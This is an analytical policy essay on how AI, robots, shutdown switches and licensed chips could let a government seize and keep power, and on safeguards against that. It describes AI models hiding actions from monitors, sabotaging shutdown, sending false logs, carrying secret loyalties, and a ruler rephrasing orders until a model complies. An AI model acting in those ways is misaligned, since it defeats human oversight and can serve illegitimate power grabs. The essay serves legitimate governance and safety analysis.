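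Robots would have to do those jobs, and cost is unlikely to stop them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot cost $18 an hour to run in 2025, including the cost of buying it, and that mass production could bring this below $1. A force of 10,000 robots working around the clock would run for 87.6 million hours a year and cost

at $18 an hour: about $1.6 billion a year

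at $1 an hour: about $88 million a year

Many governments could afford either sum. The harder problem is building robots that can do the work. The same authors wrote in April 2025 that robots needed significant technical progress to match people at every task. Arresting a crowd of lawmakers inside a building is probably among the harder tasks, because the robots would have to restrain resisting people without killing them, unless the government was willing to kill.

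Current forecasts mostly don't estimate when a government could defy its courts without human help. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best AI researchers to arrive in 2027, Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through its most important uses. A government could probably defy its courts without human help sometime after AI had automated AI research, because it would still need working robots, but before full automation, because it could manage without automated hospitals or farms.

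If the AI Futures Project is right, enforcement could plausibly need few people by the early 2030s. Erdil's forecast suggests the later 2030s, and Narayanan and Kapoor's suggests some time after 2040. These dates are rough inferences, and the first depends on research AI solving the problems of robotics within a few years. Still, a government that took control in 2027 would probably have to keep it for at least three or four years, and quite possibly for more than ten, before enforcement needed few people. A restriction like the 18-day order against Anthropic would end long before then.

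A government that controlled the best AI models could shorten the time until enforcement needs few people. It could use the models to design weapons or speed up robotics, and it could decide which parts of the state to automate first. But officials would still have to buy the machines, test them and learn to rely on them. Some of the people whose jobs were at risk would help make these decisions.

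### Machines that refuse or break down

AI systems might refuse illegal orders. Forethought does not expect them to obey leaders unconditionally by default, since many people will want them to follow the law and ordinary ethical rules. A well-trained system might be a better safeguard than a human officer, because a general can't sway it by offering a promotion or threatening relatives. Developers can also test how it responds to thousands of simulated coups before anyone relies on it.

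Copies of one model tend to behave alike, which weakens this safeguard. If 20 people decide independently and each complies with probability 0.95, the chance that all of them comply is 36%. If 20 copies of a model with the same probability of complying all make the same choice, the chance is 95%. A ruler could also try different wordings of an order on a private copy until one worked. Sounding out a human general is much more dangerous, because the general might report the conversation. Legal advice from another AI system could help the ruler make an illegal order look lawful.

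A ruler whose model kept refusing orders could have engineers retrain it. Until AI can do that work, the engineers would also be enforcers, and they could refuse or sabotage the retraining. But they would be few and easy to watch. A government that already controlled the leading developer might find enough engineers willing to help, especially if it told them the model was malfunctioning during an emergency.

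Machines also need electricity, spare parts and repairs, so a government that had replaced its soldiers would still depend on electricians. Workers at power stations and data centres could strike, and foreign suppliers could stop sending chips. This makes permanent control much harder as long as people do most physical work. But a strike takes time to have an effect, and a government might need only a few hours to arrest its opponents. It could also stockpile parts beforehand and use its remaining machines to guard the power stations. The need for maintenance is therefore better protection against decades of rule than against a sudden seizure of power.

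Robots that could repair power stations and build other robots would weaken this protection. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect that strikes and civil disobedience might then fail because AI workers could replace the strikers. To reach that point, a country would need an enormous industrial base, including chip factories that currently depend on equipment from several countries. Replacing all human workers would probably take much longer than replacing a few thousand soldiers and police.

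### Rivals inside and outside the regime

A ruler's closest allies would also have reasons to resist automation. Ministers and generals are useful to a ruler partly because other people follow them, so if machines did their subordinates' work, the ruler might no longer need them either. They could demand shared control of the machines before agreeing to automation. But like officers in a coup, each might stay silent for fear that the others would.

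The ruler also couldn't be sure that the machines were loyal. A president who bought robot soldiers from one company would have to trust that they didn't secretly serve its chief executive. A cautious president would want outside experts to inspect them, and would then have to trust the inspectors. This mistrust could slow automation or lead several people to share the machines' passwords. Sharing them protects the public less if the people who hold them have all agreed to keep everyone else out.

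Rulers also die, and their successors often want something different. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AI could remove this limit, because an AI-run institution could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them for millions of years. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how this might work with a constitution. The constitution's founders would give an AI system the power to enforce it and store copies of the system in several places. They or their machines would occasionally reload the original to check that newer systems had not drifted from the founders' goals. The essay compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means and treating their answers as final.

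Exact copying makes goals easier to preserve than in a human institution, where each generation reinterprets what it inherits. But accurate storage wouldn't prevent a fight over which version to enforce, and the founders might discover too late that they had described their goals badly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and let it defend itself, while an emergency agency in one country would start with much less support.

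Foreign states are therefore a serious obstacle to permanent control. They could give refuge to opponents, cut off trade, sabotage data centres or even go to war. They would also keep developing their own AI, and with open models only months behind the leading closed ones, a single government would struggle to stay far ahead. However, other governments would be reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed country to restore its citizens' rights, so those citizens could lose any means of removing their government even if it never dominated its neighbours.

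Rivalry with foreign states also gives governments a reason to automate. A general who feared that China was about to deploy robot soldiers would find it hard to argue for delaying American ones until lawyers agreed whose orders they should follow. And if AI progress became fast enough to give one country an overwhelming military lead, whoever had seized power there could extend their control abroad. Other countries are the best remaining check on such a government, but only while they can keep up.

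## Shutdown switches and chip registries as means of seizing control

A government that could switch off other people's chips remotely would need fewer soldiers and police to keep control of frontier AI. Most people who propose shutdown mechanisms or compute registries want instead to stop a dangerous model before it does more harm. Such a mechanism becomes a means of seizing control if its holder can not only stop AI but also choose who keeps running it.

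| Lever | Likely holder | What it does | Can the holder decide who keeps running AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to a developer | A government department | Stops or restricts models that the developer hosts | Yes, by ordering some developers to stop and not others |
| Order to a cloud provider | A government department or a court | Cuts off a customer's compute | Yes, among that provider's customers |
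| Compute registry | A regulator | Shows who owns chips and where they are | Not by itself |
| Location checks on chips | The Commerce Department | Show whether a chip has left its approved destination | Not by itself, though officials could refuse new sales |
| Chips with a renewable licence | A regulator, working with the chip-maker | Stop or slow a chip when its licence lapses | Yes, for every chip with the mechanism |

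### Orders to developers and cloud providers

An order to a developer can work within hours, as the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic did. Rozenshtein calls the letter's effect a global kill switch. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. If so, the order stopped one company's best products while competitors kept selling theirs. An order like this lets officials influence which developers succeed, though it doesn't give them a model of their own. The European Union's AI Office has had a similar power since August 2026, when it became able to request that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, according to Goryachev.

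Such orders affect only the copies a developer controls, which excludes published weights, as Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). A cloud provider could still cut off a customer running a published or stolen model, if officials knew which customer it was. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) explain that officials must identify the source of an incident, the measure that would stop it with the least disruption, and who has the technical means to carry it out. For example, a cloud company might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre.

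Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, imagine a case in which most of these measures fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it in a rented data centre. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs so that nothing looks wrong. The model's original developer can't stop the agent because the developer doesn't control the firm's copy. If the data centre's operator refuses to act, officials need a court order, which takes time.

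Officials could not count on cutting the electricity either. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a model's power fast enough. These obstacles would make a rogue AI harder to stop, but some would also slow an official who wanted to shut down a rival. They would restrain a government much less if it was willing to break the law and had people willing to help.

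### Registries and location checks

Officials have to find a data centre before they can disconnect it, and a compute registry would help them do so. They could also use it to see where to send an order or the police. A registry can't stop a chip by itself, but it would make the other means of control more effective. It would also help a president who wanted to reallocate chips under the Defense Production Act.

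A registry needs a size threshold, and a high one would miss a great deal. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress defined a "covered data center" by a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations, presumably per second. If each chip could do 10¹⁵ operations a second, that would take 100,000 chips in one place. A data centre half that size would escape the definition. Running at 40% of its theoretical speed, it could do 10²⁶ operations in

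10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 5 × 10¹⁹) = 5 million seconds, or about 58 days

That would be enough to train most of the Claude models released in 2026. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that each of these took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so a registry covering every site able to run a stolen model would have to include many ordinary businesses and universities.

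Congress is closer to requiring location checks. The Chip Security Act, which would help catch people smuggling AI chips into China, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to none, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. The bill would require a way to show whether anyone had diverted chips sent abroad. The Commerce Department could choose among methods such as inspections, statements from companies, and pings, in which a chip signals its location.

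A ping can limit where a chip might be because no signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds, it can be no further away than

300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Checking a chip's location by ping doesn't show what the chip is computing or for whom. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, argues that these checks don't enable government surveillance. That is plausible for a single ping, but a record of all the pings would amount to a registry of exported chips.

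The Semiconductor Industry Association called the Chip Security Act's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, who supports the bill, said representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections, which could give smugglers time to move chips before an inspector arrives. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound because surprise inspections work best.

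The Senate version could lead to much closer control. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Commerce Department would spend up to a year assessing further mechanisms, including ways to verify what a chip is computing. The department could then make some of them compulsory within two years, without another vote in Congress. Officials who knew what each exported chip was computing could enforce rules about its use.

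The Chip Security Act may soon become law as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Sen. Banks, 2026) listed it among three chip bills due to join the Senate's defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. The version of the Act that passed the House committee covers only chips sent abroad, so it would give the US government little new power over American developers. Foreign customers have more to worry about. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) quotes a European commissioner who wants to ensure that "nobody has a kill switch" over Europe's critical systems.

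### Chips that need permission to run

Researchers have proposed chips that need a licence to keep working. Slashdot, a technology news site, describes a design in which each chip holds a digitally signed certificate, which the chip-maker administers and a regulator periodically renews. When the certificate expires, the chip stops or slows down. The regulator could also change which uses are allowed by remotely updating the chip's built-in software.

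If a developer's chips need renewable licences to run, officials can stop the developer simply by letting the licences lapse. A judge can void a shutdown order, but to undo a lapse, the judge would have to make officials issue new licences.

Suppose an authority owns 5% of all licensed chips. Licences last 90 days, and those of the other owners expire at an even rate. The authority renews its own and lets the rest lapse. After t days, its share of the chips still working is

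5 ÷ (5 + 95 × (1 − t ÷ 90))

The authority's share of working chips reaches 9.5% on day 45, 34% on day 81 and 100% on day 90, without it buying any chips or sending anyone into a data centre. The other owners would still have more than 90% of the working chips for the first six weeks, which would give them some time to sue or find a way round the licences. If licences lasted only seven days, they would lose the use of half their chips in three and a half days. Short licences are better for stopping a dangerous model quickly, but they also make a seizure faster.

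Licences would not cover every chip. Chips already installed without the mechanism would keep running, some countries would make their own chips, and owners would try to tamper with the chips they have. The authority would also need help from a few engineers at the chip-maker.

Criminals or foreign spies might also learn to turn the chips off, and Slashdot reports that the researchers themselves warned of this. CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* similarly argues that compulsory kill switches for AI agents would endanger critical infrastructure. Customers could decline to buy the Clipper chip, but they might have no alternative to AI chips with a licence if every leading chip-maker had to include one.

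One way to make a seizure harder is to require several parties to approve a large training run before the chips will carry it out. Suppose there are n keyholders and any k of them can approve a run. Someone who wants to approve their own runs needs to control k keyholders. To block everyone else's, they need to control n − k + 1. A seizure requires both, so they need whichever number is larger. With five keyholders:

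| Approvals needed | Keyholders needed to run one's own AI | Keyholders needed to block everyone else | Keyholders needed to do both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

A simple majority is therefore the easiest rule to exploit. Requiring only one approval is a weak safeguard, because any keyholder could let a dangerous run go ahead. Unanimity protects best against both dangers, but it lets one keyholder stop everyone, perhaps to extract a favour. The numbers also hold only if the keyholders are independent. Five agencies that answer to the same president would be closer to one keyholder, so some of the keys would have to go to courts, companies or other countries.

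### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026) would require some AI companies to be able to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. It would not put anything in chips. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in the US Congress on 23 July. It was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their leadership, wanted it passed before the current Congress ended.

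The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices and the company offering it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A lawyer told TechTarget that few companies would meet the revenue test. Read literally, that test would also exclude a completely new model in its first year, because it would have no earnings from the year before. Homeland Security would update the definitions annually and could close this gap.

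Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. An incident is covered if a model's unintended behaviour kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage. It is also covered, even if nobody is harmed, if a model sabotages a shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor or pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. AI agents already do some of these things, so officials might soon have a reason to act.

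The bill applies only to incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The breach at Hugging Face in July began during an OpenAI test, so the bill might not apply to it. The bill also covers only systems that a company offers to others, and the agent was partly based on an unreleased model. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill addresses the breach. A court might agree, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agent had left. The sponsors' draft is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, which may explain why the wording fits the case poorly.

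Lieu's office also says the bill addresses the problem behind the June order against Anthropic, but the weakness reported in Fable 5 would probably not have been a covered incident. Nobody had died, and a user who gets round a model's safeguards has not made the model pursue a goal of its own. The Commerce Department might therefore have gone back to export controls.

Under the bill, once the Secretary of Homeland Security had determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order any response "proportionate" to it, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could require the company to shut the system down or suspend particular accounts. With the power to suspend accounts, officials could respond to a real incident by cutting off some users and leaving others connected, including government agencies. The Secretary could name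 only accounts that posed a risk of another incident or of breaking the law or the company's terms of service, but many accounts break some term of service.

A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the D.C. Circuit, which sided with the Pentagon against Anthropic in September. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so. It also sets no end date for the orders, so a company might need the Secretary's agreement or a court victory to resume whatever the order had stopped.

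Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. These sums are small for the largest developers. Anthropic's recurring revenue in August was roughly $178 million a day, so the largest fine would be about 11% of that. A company might find it cheaper to pay than to shut down its main product, so the government would probably rely instead on the part of the bill that lets the Attorney General ask a court to enforce the law.

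The bill has some protections against a takeover. It requires the company to preserve its weights but not to hand them over, and it gives officials no right to run the model. It also calls for Homeland Security to consider a graduated approach, in which a company might first slow a model down, disable one of its abilities or move customers to an earlier version. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government lacked proportionate remedies like these when it acted against Anthropic.

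### Building a switch before anyone agrees who should hold it

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the broadest case for preparing in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They think the present course of AI development is likely to end in catastrophe, and they want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI around the world. Governments would later use it to halt frontier development together. Barnett and Scher compare this plan with an American national project, light regulation, and countries deterring one another by sabotage, and judge all three alternatives unacceptably dangerous.

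Barnett and Scher's strongest argument is that governments need to prepare. Colgan and colleagues show how little officials could do in a hurry today, and a government can't install new mechanisms in millions of chips after a model has escaped. Barnett and Scher also want to prevent authoritarian lock-in. But a switch built for a joint halt would be useful to the national project they oppose. If one government learned to control all the chips first, it could halt its rivals and keep developing AI itself.

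Critics already see signs of capture. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the June shutdown "a new instrument of state power". Ibrahim (2026), in *'AI Kill Switch Act' won't stop rogue AI*, argues that Lieu's bill would give the government sweeping power and seriously harm competition and security. The bill would at least set some conditions for shutdowns, while the Commerce Department had none written for that purpose when it acted in June. But the bill would leave the department's existing powers in place, so officials could choose whichever law restrained them less.

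Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, find it dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Lieu's bill is clear only about who would trigger it. The Secretary would decide whether an incident had happened and what to shut off, within a loose requirement of proportionality. Requiring an outside body to confirm the incident within a few days would make the power harder to abuse without slowing the first response.

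Barnett and Scher's switch could address the fear that someone would use it to seize control if it also applied to whoever held it. For example, the rules might stop every training run above a certain size, including the government's, and require the same approvals to restart any of them. A government that refused to include its own models would be asking for more than a safety measure. Compliance would be hard to verify because outsiders would be least able to inspect the government's most secret data centres.

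### When strong models need fewer chips

All controls on chips become less effective if developers can train equally good models with less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ next year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ the year after. Kaplan likewise wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that some models trained with under 10²⁶ operations advanced the frontier.

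The $100 million test in Lieu's bill could therefore become outdated quickly. Suppose a rented chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations would cost

10²⁶ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) × $2 ≈ $111 million

A year later, a developer could train an equally capable model for about $19 million. The bill might still cover that model if "developed" includes the cost of experiments and failed runs, but the text is unclear on this. Homeland Security could lower the threshold each year, but that would give it power over many more companies. To keep the power to halt models at a fixed level of capability, a government would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips.

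A government that only wanted to stay ahead of its rivals would have less to fear. Imagine that an authority has 100 times as much compute as its nearest rival, and that both can use the same algorithms. Even if neither adds any chips, the rival can match what the authority does today after

log 100 ÷ log 6 ≈ 2.6 years

By then the authority will have improved by the same factor, and it will still have 100 times as much compute. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens chip controls more as a way of slowing AI development than as a way of keeping a lead. The lead may not always matter, because a rival that only needs AI good enough to protect its networks or build a weapon could have it in less than three years.

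Controlling chips could also help the authority discover better algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. If the authority kept its discoveries secret, its lead would grow. But researchers change jobs, and rivals can often work out a method once they know it exists, so the authority would probably have to control what its researchers published and where they worked, as well as who had the chips.

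## Which safeguards would matter most

Requiring several parties to approve a shutdown is one of many ways to make lock-in less likely. Some safeguards would make it harder for officials to take control of frontier AI after a crisis. Others would make officials give control back, or keep them dependent on people who can refuse them. The table sorts ten safeguards by which step each would mainly undermine in the argument that a crisis would lead to lock-in.

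| Safeguard | Step it would mainly break | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defined triggers for emergency powers | Consolidation | Slower response to a crisis nobody foresaw | Officials judge whether events meet them |
| A named civilian lead agency | Consolidation | Little money, some lost flexibility | The president can overrule or bypass it |
| Independent evaluators | Consolidation, and control that lasts | Scarce experts and access to secrets | They may depend on the government for their licences |
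| Laws passed in calm, with expiry dates | Control that lasts | A power may lapse during a real danger | Congress may keep renewing it |
| Several approvals for a shutdown or seizure | Consolidation | Hours or days of delay | The approvers may answer to the same person |
| Shared access to the best models | Control that lasts | More risk of theft and misuse | Whoever hosts the models can cut others off |
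| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Entrenchment | Some wrongly refused lawful orders | Whoever controls training can remove the refusals |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Entrenchment | Outsiders see the model, its data and its code | A well-hidden loyalty may escape them |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Entrenchment | Higher prices and systems that fit together badly | Part of an army may be enough for a coup |
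| People in posts where refusal counts | Entrenchment | Slower and more expensive operations | A ruler can replace them with loyalists |

### Laws passed before a crisis

Before a crisis, nobody knows which party or agency will end up with emergency powers. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders therefore have good reason to support limits. Once a crisis has put one of them in charge, that leader has less reason to do so.

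By 4 December 2026 Congress had three major bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. These two bills would rely on independent verification organisations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use.

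Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps in 2026 together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step did. Under a licensing law, refusals would be formal, so developers could challenge them in court. But the law would also make consolidation more durable by giving the Commerce Department a permanent veto over releases.

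The main problem with the SAFE AI Act is that the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. If the bill became law in March 2027, the standards and evaluators that should inform those orders might not be in place until September 2028. Hashim and colleagues object to the delay because AI is advancing so quickly. The delay would also let officials halt models long before some of the checks on that power existed. Congress could reduce this danger by making any early halting order expire after a few weeks unless a court extended it.

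Congress may not pass any of these bills soon. The FRONTIER Act took seven weeks to go from discussion draft to introduced bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after 9/11. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the introduced version as pending in a House committee, and Trahan has since revised it. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will have to be reintroduced.

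### Triggers, lead agencies and evaluators

Triggers that depend on deaths or damage may come too late to be useful. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the July FRONTIER Act defines a "critical safety incident" to include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. None of these requires that anyone has been harmed, whereas California's rule on stolen weights does.

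Early triggers are harder to define. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control. Khan adds that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency power as covering models that pose "a serious and immediate danger." A judge could probably test whether a danger was immediate more easily than whether it was serious, though officials would make the first judgment on both.

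The US government has not settled which agency would lead the response to an AI crisis. The three bills would put the Commerce Department in charge, while the AI Kill Switch Act would put Homeland Security in charge. In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). An intelligence chief is a poor choice for most AI crises, because intelligence agencies tend to look for adversaries and can classify the reasons for their decisions. A law that named a civilian department would at least make it obvious when another office had taken over.

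Naming the agency would not make it independent of the president. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would appoint an Under Secretary to write the rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee the verification organisations. Because those organisations would need the Under Secretary's approval to stay in business, they might hesitate to contradict the government about an emergency.

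There are also hardly any private evaluators. *The path for federal frontier AI governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, argues that the government must do the work first because no independent private market for it exists yet. Khan notes that with roughly five frontier laboratories, government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. That is true of independence from the companies, but to guard against a government takeover, evaluators must also be independent of the government. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Schiff called in September for "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies. His proposal would come closer to providing that independence if the monitors also reported to Congress.

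An earlier version of the FRONTIER proposal spread authority further. State attorneys general could have opted to receive the companies' non-public safety information and would have shared enforcement with the federal government, so that it "isn't a single point of failure" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a state or federal attorney general could have gone to court if a verifier found a model too dangerous to release. The verifier would have made the finding, the attorney general would have brought the lawsuit, and the court would have decided it.

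States may gain other powers, since none of the current bills would override stronger state laws. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), California proposed in November emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. State officials could use such powers to stop a developer that the federal government was protecting. They probably could not stop a model that federal agencies ran, because states generally cannot regulate the federal government.

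### The powers that contain a rogue system

In August 2026, Mengesha and colleagues, working with the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, tested a method for identifying the capabilities a government would need in an AI crisis. For each scenario, they judged whether each capability would help and whether a competent government could improvise it in time. The gap between the capabilities needed and those a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for concentration of power, compared with 38% for biological attacks and 36% for cyberattacks. Existing institutions, such as those for public health emergencies, could apparently do more of the work in the last two scenarios.

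These figures are only illustrative. The team did the rating itself and covered 13 of its 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Someone else might have chosen other scenarios or scored the same ones differently. The difference between the two pairs of crises is large enough to check with more raters, but not large enough to base a budget on.

The pilot also separated capabilities that would help in many crises from those needed only in the worst. Mobilising institutions and acting with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules tested. But when the team counted only capabilities that could change the outcome without severe side effects, containing a deployed model came first, qualifying in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions qualified in 4%. The capabilities needed only in existential scenarios were all forms of containment, covering compute, models, deployment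 and infrastructure.

A government that prepared for the worst case would therefore build the powers most useful for taking control of the industry. The team scored each capability's side effects, but its instructions were to consider when "a good-faith government" would use the capability. So the scores don't reflect the chance that officials would use a containment power against a rival company or an opposition party.

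Giving up these powers would not be safe. In the pilot, the worst concentration-of-power scenarios also required containment, because cutting off a small group's computers may be the way to stop it from seizing power with AI. If only the president could order the cutoff, nobody could use it against the president. At least one court or other body outside the executive would need the authority to order it, and technicians willing to carry out the order.

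Congress could also set different rules for stopping a model and for taking it over. One official might be able to halt a model for 72 hours, including any copies the government was using. Extending the halt would require court approval. Officials would need several approvals before they could exempt a user, move chips to another developer or obtain a model's weights, because these decisions let them choose who keeps running AI. The AI Kill Switch Act requires Homeland Security only to consult two other officials, both of whom also answer to the president.

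Shared approval can cause harmful delays. During a cyberattack, the government might need a halted model to repair the power grid, and hospitals could lose electricity while judges considered an exemption. Congress could reduce the delay by having judges on call and approving a few essential uses beforehand. The list of uses would have to be short and public, or officials could use it to keep their own models running while everyone else's stopped.

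### The same models for courts, Congress and competitors

Forethought recommends that developers share their models' capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive access. It also wants the executive and the legislature to each have their own technical experts. These measures would help outsiders challenge claims of an emergency. For instance, if officials claimed that a model was too dangerous to release, a judge could have an expert test it. Forethought also expects a group planning a coup to use AI to find weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Congress could look for those weaknesses and fix them first.

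The objection is that every extra holder of a model creates another chance for someone to steal or misuse it. If each holder had a 2% chance of losing the weights in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance that at least one of five holders lost them would be

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

Courts and Congress could avoid most of this risk by using a model on the developer's computers. But whoever controlled those computers could cut off their access, perhaps by claiming that a legislator's staff had misused the model. A reasonable compromise would be to have the developer host the model, allow it to suspend access only with a judge's approval, and keep one sealed copy in a facility that the executive branch did not run.

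To preserve competition, rival suppliers need their own staff, chips and models. A company with temporary access to a competitor's model can use it but can't improve it, and would be helpless if the government took over the model's developer. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

### AI that follows the law

Forethought wants developers to put rules against helping with coups in their model specs, which describe how a model should behave, and in their terms of service for government contracts. The rules would require AI systems to follow the law, and require those that do AI research to refuse to insert secret loyalties or bypass security. Several independent groups would then try to trick the models into breaking the rules.

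A law-following AI would still have to decide what the law was. The two courts that heard Anthropic's challenges to the Pentagon in 2026 reached opposite conclusions, though under different statutes. In such a dispute, a model told only to obey the law might refuse too much or accept whatever government lawyers said. It would refuse more reliably if it had a short list of prohibited acts, such as detaining legislators, stopping a vote count or helping officials defy a final court ruling. The list would still miss some cases, including orders like the one Colonel Kim refused in Seoul before he could be sure it was illegal.

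A refusal of this kind should be compatible with the Pentagon's demand that its suppliers allow "any lawful use", but the Pentagon would probably want to decide for itself what was lawful. The D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic could also let officials treat a model that refuses orders as a supply-chain risk. Congress would have to prohibit that before developers could safely sell such models to the armed forces.

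Whoever controls a model's training can remove its refusals. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes while seizing power. But it argues that a leader acting alone could not remove some of them, such as government oversight and terms of service that a developer enforces technically, and that others would be harder to remove if they worked well and had wide support. This argument is stronger for a rogue chief executive than for a president who already controls both the overseers and the developer. An alternative is to build weapons that cannot load a new version of a model until inspectors who report to Congress have approved it. A leader who wanted an obedient version would then need the inspectors' help or enough time to rebuild the weapons.

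### Audits, several suppliers and people who can refuse

A model could pass tests of how it handles unlawful orders and still have a secret loyalty that appears only in particular circumstances. Forethought therefore recommends inspecting the model, its training data and its training code, and securing all three even against the developer's senior executives. It admits that detecting a secret loyalty could be very difficult, especially if the developer had much better technology than the auditors. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, but auditors who tested only for dangerous capabilities could easily miss a secret loyalty.

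Buying military AI from several companies protects against one compromised developer but gives the armed forces more developers to worry about. Suppose each supplier's models have an independent 5% chance of being secretly loyal to someone. With one supplier, there is a 5% chance that all the army's AI is compromised. With three:

chance that all three are compromised: 0.05³ ≈ 0.01%

chance that at least one is compromised: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

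The second number matters because coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, as Forethought notes. Having several suppliers would therefore help most if the other companies' machines could detect and resist a mutiny, and if no single supplier equipped all the units in the capital. Forethought adds that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, which guards against the commander as well as the supplier.

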